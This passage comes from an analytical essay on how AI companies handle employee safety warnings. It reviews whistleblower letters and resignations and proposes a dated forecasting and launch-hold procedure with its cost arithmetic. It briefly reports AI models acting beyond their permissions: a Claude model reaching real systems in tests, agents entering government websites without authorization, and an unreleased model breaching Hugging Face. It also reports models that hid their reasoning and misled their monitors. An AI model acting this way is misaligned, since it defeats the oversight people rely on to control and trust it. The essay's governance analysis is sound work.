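The Right to Warn letter followed in June, after the exit terms had changed. Its signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, about half the signatories were anonymous,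 and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The letter's demand about confidential information would be hard for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other processes had failed. Its demand for an anonymous route was more practical. OpenAI responded by citing its safety record, its existing hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October. SB 53 later required an anonymous internal channel and protected safety staff who report to the attorney general. The letter probably helped lawmakers see the problem, though nobody can say how much, and no AI company is known to have delayed a model because of it.

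### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

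Coxon gave up his equity, which suggests that he meant what he said, although he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Two colleagues who stayed, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) still described Hubinger as Anthropic's head of alignment science, so a senior researcher could evidently say this and keep the job. But Anthropic's executives had also warned of similar dangers, and an employer can more easily tolerate a general statement about extinction than a public objection to an upcoming launch.

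BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported a broader reaction in Congress than after earlier warnings from AI staff. Dozens of members called for action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, listed proposals for a compulsory "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence and a special committee on AI. House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

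A week after the posts, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* still reported on a draft bill and a framework.

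The companies did more than Congress. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records their actions over the rest of the month. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and he and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25, three days before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 29, leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that promised internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

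Other events besides Coxon's resignation were pushing toward the same outcomes. The day after his posts, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model reaching real systems during a test. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gained access to US and Australian government websites without permission. Those incidents explain the training pause at least as well as a resignation from a rival company does. Researchers inside OpenAI had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei may also have been planning the essay before Coxon resigned.

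On September 9, the day after Coxon's posts, California's governor signed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The legislature had passed them by the end of August, so the posts can't be why they passed.

Coxon's resignation does not meet the test for a successful challenge. He named no launch or training run that he wanted Anthropic to stop, so there is no specific advice to compare with what the company did. He may have made it easier for executives to slow down by showing them how worried the public was. A forecaster who wants to change a particular decision would do better to resign over a specific plan and say, as far as confidentiality allows, what would have made it acceptable.

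### Staff concerns in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false, harmless-sounding explanation. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

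Talking anonymously to a reporter lets employees raise concerns in public without resigning. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, and they came from two rival companies. But they are a small share of the thousands of people at those companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones, so "many" could mean a tenth of the safety staff or most of them.

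OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The delay is a concrete sacrifice, but Anthropic didn't say how long it lasted or whether staff had asked for it. OpenAI's requirements may prove more important, although saying that they could slow releases doesn't commit the company to delaying any. Neither company disputed in its reply that many employees have these doubts.

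Some people at the companies want to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face breach supports this, since an unreleased model was responsible. Internal use could also weaken safety teams, because executives most need their approval at launch. Without a launch, use of a model could spread gradually through the company, with no single decision for anyone to challenge.

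SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so the staff who made the assessments can check them but the public can't. The law protects those staff if they report to the attorney general that the company misled the state about their findings.

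## A design for forecasting and escalation inside an AI company

An employee who takes a warning to a regulator has usually run out of options inside the company. A better internal procedure would settle more disagreements while leadership can still change the plan. Other institutions have used most parts of the procedure below, but no AI company is known to have combined them.

The procedure assumes that the forecasting team is protected. Nobody can dismiss the team's head without the consent of the board's safety committee, since banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the financial crisis. The team also receives a fixed share of computing power every quarter, which is easier to check than the four-year promise OpenAI made to its Superalignment team. However, the committee may protect a poor forecaster for too long.

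### One warning, step by step

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in June. In April, before anyone has tested the finished model, the forecasting team and the chief executive each write down their forecasts without seeing the other's. The team gives a 40% chance that the model will take over a test network in at least five of ten attempts. If it does, and the company launches with its present monitoring, the team gives a 5% chance that criminals will use the model to black out a large region, at a cost of about $20 billion. The chief executive's figures are 15% and 1%. The company secretary, who works for the board, dates both forecasts and locks them.

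Prendergast showed that employees drift toward what the boss believes, which is harder to do when they haven't seen the boss's forecast. Filing the forecasts before the tests also stops either side from claiming later that it expected the result. The forecasts take little staff time, but they may create costly legal exposure. If a blackout follows, the victims' lawyers will ask for the document in which the company's staff put the chance at 5%, so the company's lawyers may prefer vaguer wording. TEPCO's tsunami estimate, which came without a probability, shows why the company should keep the number.

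Leadership sets the trigger on the same day, at five successes in ten attempts. An executive who chose it after seeing the score could set it just above that score. A trigger based on so few attempts will sometimes be wrong. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would set it off in 15% of test rounds, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would fail to set it off in 17%. More attempts would reduce both errors but use more computing power. The team can also set off the trigger itself, with written reasons, when it sees a problem that nobody thought to test for. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off would have needed this option.

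The tests finish on the Wednesday before the launch, and the model has succeeded six times. That result automatically sets a deadline for a response, so nobody has to be brave enough to complain. At NASA, Rodney Rocha wrote an email about Columbia's damaged wing but never sent it. The chief executive now has five working days to answer the team, and the board's committee then has up to five more to decide. The State Department's normal 30 to 60 days would be too long here. Five days may be too few for a careful analysis, and some answers will be hasty.

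The company can't launch the model or give it to more people internally until the process ends. The hold has to cover internal use because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly requires managers to answer a non-concurrence before the agency issues the disputed document. If the chief executive doesn't answer, the hold continues. If the committee has the answer and does nothing for five days, the hold ends and the company may launch. Neither executives nor the team can therefore win by stalling. The hold costs the company $20 million per working day, or $200 million if it lasts all ten.

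The chief executive has to answer in writing, giving their own probability and saying which of the team's assumptions are wrong. In this case the chief executive stays at 1%, because blacking out a region takes knowledge of industrial equipment that the test didn't measure. They add that a rival will launch within two weeks. These are reasonable arguments, and the team can now reply to them. Daniel Kokotajlo had much less to reply to when, by his account, Sam Altman seemed to agree with him and little changed. Writing the answer takes some of the chief executive's time and creates another document that could be used in court.

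The company secretary sends the committee the April forecasts, the test result and the answer together. The chief executive can't substitute a summary, and if someone has persuaded the team to soften its advice since April, the directors can see the difference. They question the team with no managers in the room. Meanwhile, engineers replay the six successful attacks and find that the company's monitoring catches only two. The committee allows the launch after ten working days, but only vetted customers may let the model operate on outside networks until the monitoring improves. Part-time directors can do this a few times a year, though probably not every month. They may still judge the evidence badly.

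The warning has reached "terms changed" and passes the test for a successful challenge. The plan, the advice and the outcome are all on file with dates. Outsiders lacked such a record when they tried to judge the Astra pause.

Afterward, someone outside the team scores the forecasts. On the hacking test, the team's Brier score is 0.36 and the chief executive's is 0.72 (lower is better). The question about a blackout is void because the company didn't launch with its old monitoring. But the scorer can still check whether the rival launched within two weeks, as the chief executive predicted. Leadership's reasons for going ahead are forecasts too, and a company that scores only its safety staff won't find out how reliable those reasons are. A team might improve its record by choosing easy questions, so the scorer should set some of them.

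### The arithmetic of a hold

Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *H* the harm, *r* the fraction of the harm that a hold would prevent and *C* the cost of the delay. The hold is worthwhile if

p × r × H > C

If a $20 billion harm has a 5% chance of happening and a hold would halve the expected harm, the hold has an expected benefit of $0.5 billion, and the delay costs $0.2 billion. The break-even chance is 2%. At the chief executive's estimate of 1%, the benefit would be $0.1 billion, which is less than the cost of the delay, so both sides are reasoning correctly from their own estimates. The committee only has to decide whether the chance is above 2%.

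This calculation counts everyone's losses, but most of the harm from a blackout would fall on people outside the company. If the company expected to pay only $3 billion of the $20 billion, the hold would be worth $75 million to its shareholders, well below the cost of the delay. The hold would pay for itself only if the company bore at least 40% of the harm. An executive who looks only at the company's accounts will therefore refuse many holds that are good for the public, even if the forecasts are accurate. The committee's instructions should require it to count harm to outsiders.

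On average, 19 out of 20 such holds will look needless. Twenty holds would cost $4 billion and prevent an average of $10 billion of harm, but there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 warnings would be right. The company would then have spent $4 billion without preventing any harm, even though the team had done nothing wrong.

Judging the team by the share of its holds that prove justified would therefore be a mistake. If leadership expected half to be justified, the team would learn not to report risks it considered less than 50% likely, including the one in the example, where the warning was worth a net $0.3 billion. Paying the team for each hold would be just as bad, because the team would then place holds on 1% risks that aren't worth the delay.

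The record of holds is also too short to show whether a team exaggerates. All 20 warnings would turn out to be false alarms 82% of the time if each had a 1% chance of being right, and 36% of the time if the team's 5% estimate were accurate. Twenty false alarms in a row should therefore make leadership somewhat more suspicious, but they are far from proof. If ten companies pooled their results, they would have 200 holds. About ten of those should be justified if the 5% estimate is accurate and about two if the true figure is 1%, a difference that is fairly easy to detect.

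A single company has to judge its forecasting team on questions it can settle sooner, such as whether models passed the tests about as often as the team predicted, and whether engineers found a flaw when the team warned of one. The second question matters because a successful hold prevents the harm that would have shown it was justified. If engineers fix the monitoring and no blackout follows, the warning looks wrong unless somebody has recorded that the old monitoring missed four attacks in six. A team also deserves credit for withdrawing a warning quickly once the evidence improves.

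The same formula helps set the length of a hold. Suppose the first three days of extra work would prevent 40% of the harm and the next seven only another 10%. The first three days would prevent an expected $0.4 billion in harm and cost $60 million. The next seven would prevent $0.1 billion and cost $140 million, so the company should stop after three. A team asking for more time should have to say what it expects to learn.

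### Three lines of defense

Banks and many other large companies have a standard way to divide up risk management, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts to AI companies. The researchers and product managers who build a model form the first line and are responsible for managing its risks. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line, which helps the first and challenges it. Internal audit forms the third line, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

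A forecasting team would fit best in the second line, where it would still be part of management. Schuett is wary of giving second-line duties to technical safety and governance teams because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. That worry is fair for a research group but applies less to forecasters, whose job is already to estimate harm. They would still need to know that their job includes challenging a launch.

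In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed the model. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. For example, a survey of 37 heads of audit at German multinationals found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, though, and the managers may have been wrong about the risk.

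Critics say that the second line is often too close to the people making the money, and may not realize that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Several layers of checking can also make each layer careless, because everybody assumes that somebody else will catch the mistake. The invented procedure avoids some of this by naming one person who must answer by a set date. It doesn't solve the problem of access, because the forecasters can't register a forecast about a strange result that the model's builders keep to themselves.

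### Internal audit

A later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), describes the third line in more detail. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. Auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether a company was following its safety framework. They could also try to predict later test results from earlier ones, which would show directors how informative the tests are.

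Schuett also suggests that auditors receive whistleblowers' reports, although this isn't their usual role. If a research lead threatened to fire an engineer for raising a concern about a model, the engineer could go to an auditor, who works for the company but doesn't answer to management, without revealing secrets to outsiders. This arrangement would fix a weakness in Anthropic's policy, under which the officer who approves launches can also receive complaints about them.

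Schuett concedes that audit slows people down, that executives find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Executive influence is the most serious of these problems, because an auditor under it would reassure directors who ought to be worried. Schuett proposes also using outside auditors and, eventually, regulation.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, such as monitoring and access controls, and of governance, which includes escalation and overrides. Governance audits are the cheapest and interfere least with launches. Auditors of the invented procedure would need only an afternoon to compare the dates on the forecasts, the test results and the answer. But a company can keep its records in order and still miss a technical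 failure. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had written policies for handling incidents and a register of its risks, but it had left a known security hole unpatched. Auditors should therefore also rerun a few of the tests.

An audit is too slow to settle a dispute about a launch. According to Gomez and colleagues, even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and major model releases were about 110 days apart by a 2024 figure. The pace has since increased, and OpenAI had a successor to Astra ready to shelve less than four weeks after Astra's release. Auditors can tell the board whether past holds followed the rules, but forecasters and executives have to deal with current holds themselves.

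### Running labs like nuclear plants

David Robinson thinks the problem is more fundamental than missing procedures. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). After resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

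Robinson argued that OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards, and that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants and airports, which plan slowly and use "layers of redundancy" to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his summary: "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do". The other passages come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which also reports his view that stronger incentives for safety must come from outside the company.

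OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both in the previous ten days. This supports OpenAI's claim that it can stop, but Robinson's complaint was mainly about how the company works between emergencies.

Redundancy works well only if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If a shared fault also disables all three 1% of the time, about 11 in 1,000 get through. AI companies are prone to shared faults. For instance, they use AI models to monitor other models, and a single weakness in training could affect both. At the GPT-4o launch, users' liking for flattery improved several measurements at once. A human forecaster with the right to a hold is useful partly because that person is likely to fail for different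 reasons than the software.

Nuclear power is also an imperfect model. The nuclear operator TEPCO had a regulator, engineers and a good estimate of the tsunami, but it left the plant unchanged while it waited for a second opinion. Nuclear and aviation engineers also have decades of records about how their machines fail, and they seldom have to approve a new design every few months, so AI companies couldn't simply copy their rules. But they could hire some of these engineers and adopt habits such as studying near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

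Robinson wants the debate to go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture of AI companies. If he is right, executives who don't want to hear a warning could follow every step of the procedure above and learn nothing. NASA's Starliner investigation gives him some support, since managers dismissed unwelcome views despite formal dissent rules. But his own explanation for leaving also supports having rules. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes", and a hold would give people in that position ten working days to do so.

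In an interview with Ezra Klein, Robinson called for government regulation modeled on that of nuclear power or aviation. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, thought this reasonable, but noted that Robinson isn't a programmer and suspected that he had absorbed some of the industry's assumptions. Robinson lacks technical training, but his job was to prepare the safety reports, so he is a better witness on how launches were run than on what the models can do.

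### Speed, secrecy and competition

If a company released a model every month and each release triggered a ten-day hold, it would spend nearly half its working days on hold. The cheapest remedy is to test earlier. Had the tests in the example finished two weeks sooner, the whole process could have ended before the planned launch without losing any sales. But the engineers would have been testing a less finished model, so they would have had to repeat some tests at the end.

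Secrecy limits who can take part. Directors can judge a forecast without seeing instructions for an attack, so the team can give them the probability, the reasons and a description of the test. When outside specialists take part, Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the most sensitive material with internal auditors, or even with the head of audit alone. The outsiders would then depend partly on the company's answers, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. A listed company may also have to restrict share trading by everyone who sees the forecasts, but these restrictions are better than leaving out the most sensitive questions, as Google did with its prediction markets.

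Competition is a better argument against long pauses than against short holds. The hold in the example has a net benefit of $0.3 billion. If a careless rival getting ahead would cause $5 billion in expected harm, the hold is still worthwhile unless it raises the chance of that happening by more than 6 percentage points, which is a lot for ten working days. An executive who thinks the race is that close can say so in the written answer and later be scored on it. If a regulator required the same hold of every developer, much of the competitive disadvantage would disappear, which is one reason to want outside incentives, as Robinson does.

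### When holds become routine

A hold on every launch would soon become a formality, with managers adding ten days to each schedule and directors approving each launch out of habit. It would help to limit the team's discretionary holds to, for example, 20 working days a year. The team would then save them for its most serious concerns, and it could ask the committee for more days if it ran out. Automatic holds wouldn't count toward the limit. If most launches set off the automatic trigger, the committee should reconsider the trigger, but only between launches.

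A procedure can also stop working because nobody uses it. After three years without a warning, a new chief executive may not know that a written answer is due within five days. Nuclear plants and airports practice for emergencies, and an AI company could do the same once a year with an invented warning. A late answer in a drill would be embarrassing, but much less harmful than one during a real launch.

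### Signs an outsider could check

A company could publish basic figures on its warnings every year, such as response times and the number of overrides, without revealing how its models work. Auditors should check the figures, because a company that calculates its own response times might count from when the executive opens a warning instead of when it was sent. The company should report the longest response time along with the median, since one answer that took 60 days could concern the only warning that mattered. A count of zero overrides is hard to interpret, as is a count of zero reports to a hotline.

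| Sign | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the team's head | Management, but only with the board committee's consent | The executive whose plans the team reviews |
| Number of overrides in a year | Published, and the board has seen the reasons for each | Nobody counts them, or there have been none for years |
| Median and longest time to a written answer | Five working days or less, and always before launch | Some answers come after launch |
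| Forecasts filed before the test results | Nearly all | Few, or the company doesn't record the dates |
| Holds in a year | A few, some of which changed the launch | One for every launch, or none for years |
| The team's computing power | A fixed share, delivered every quarter | A promise with no delivery dates |
| Heads of the team in the past five years | One or two | A new one almost every year |
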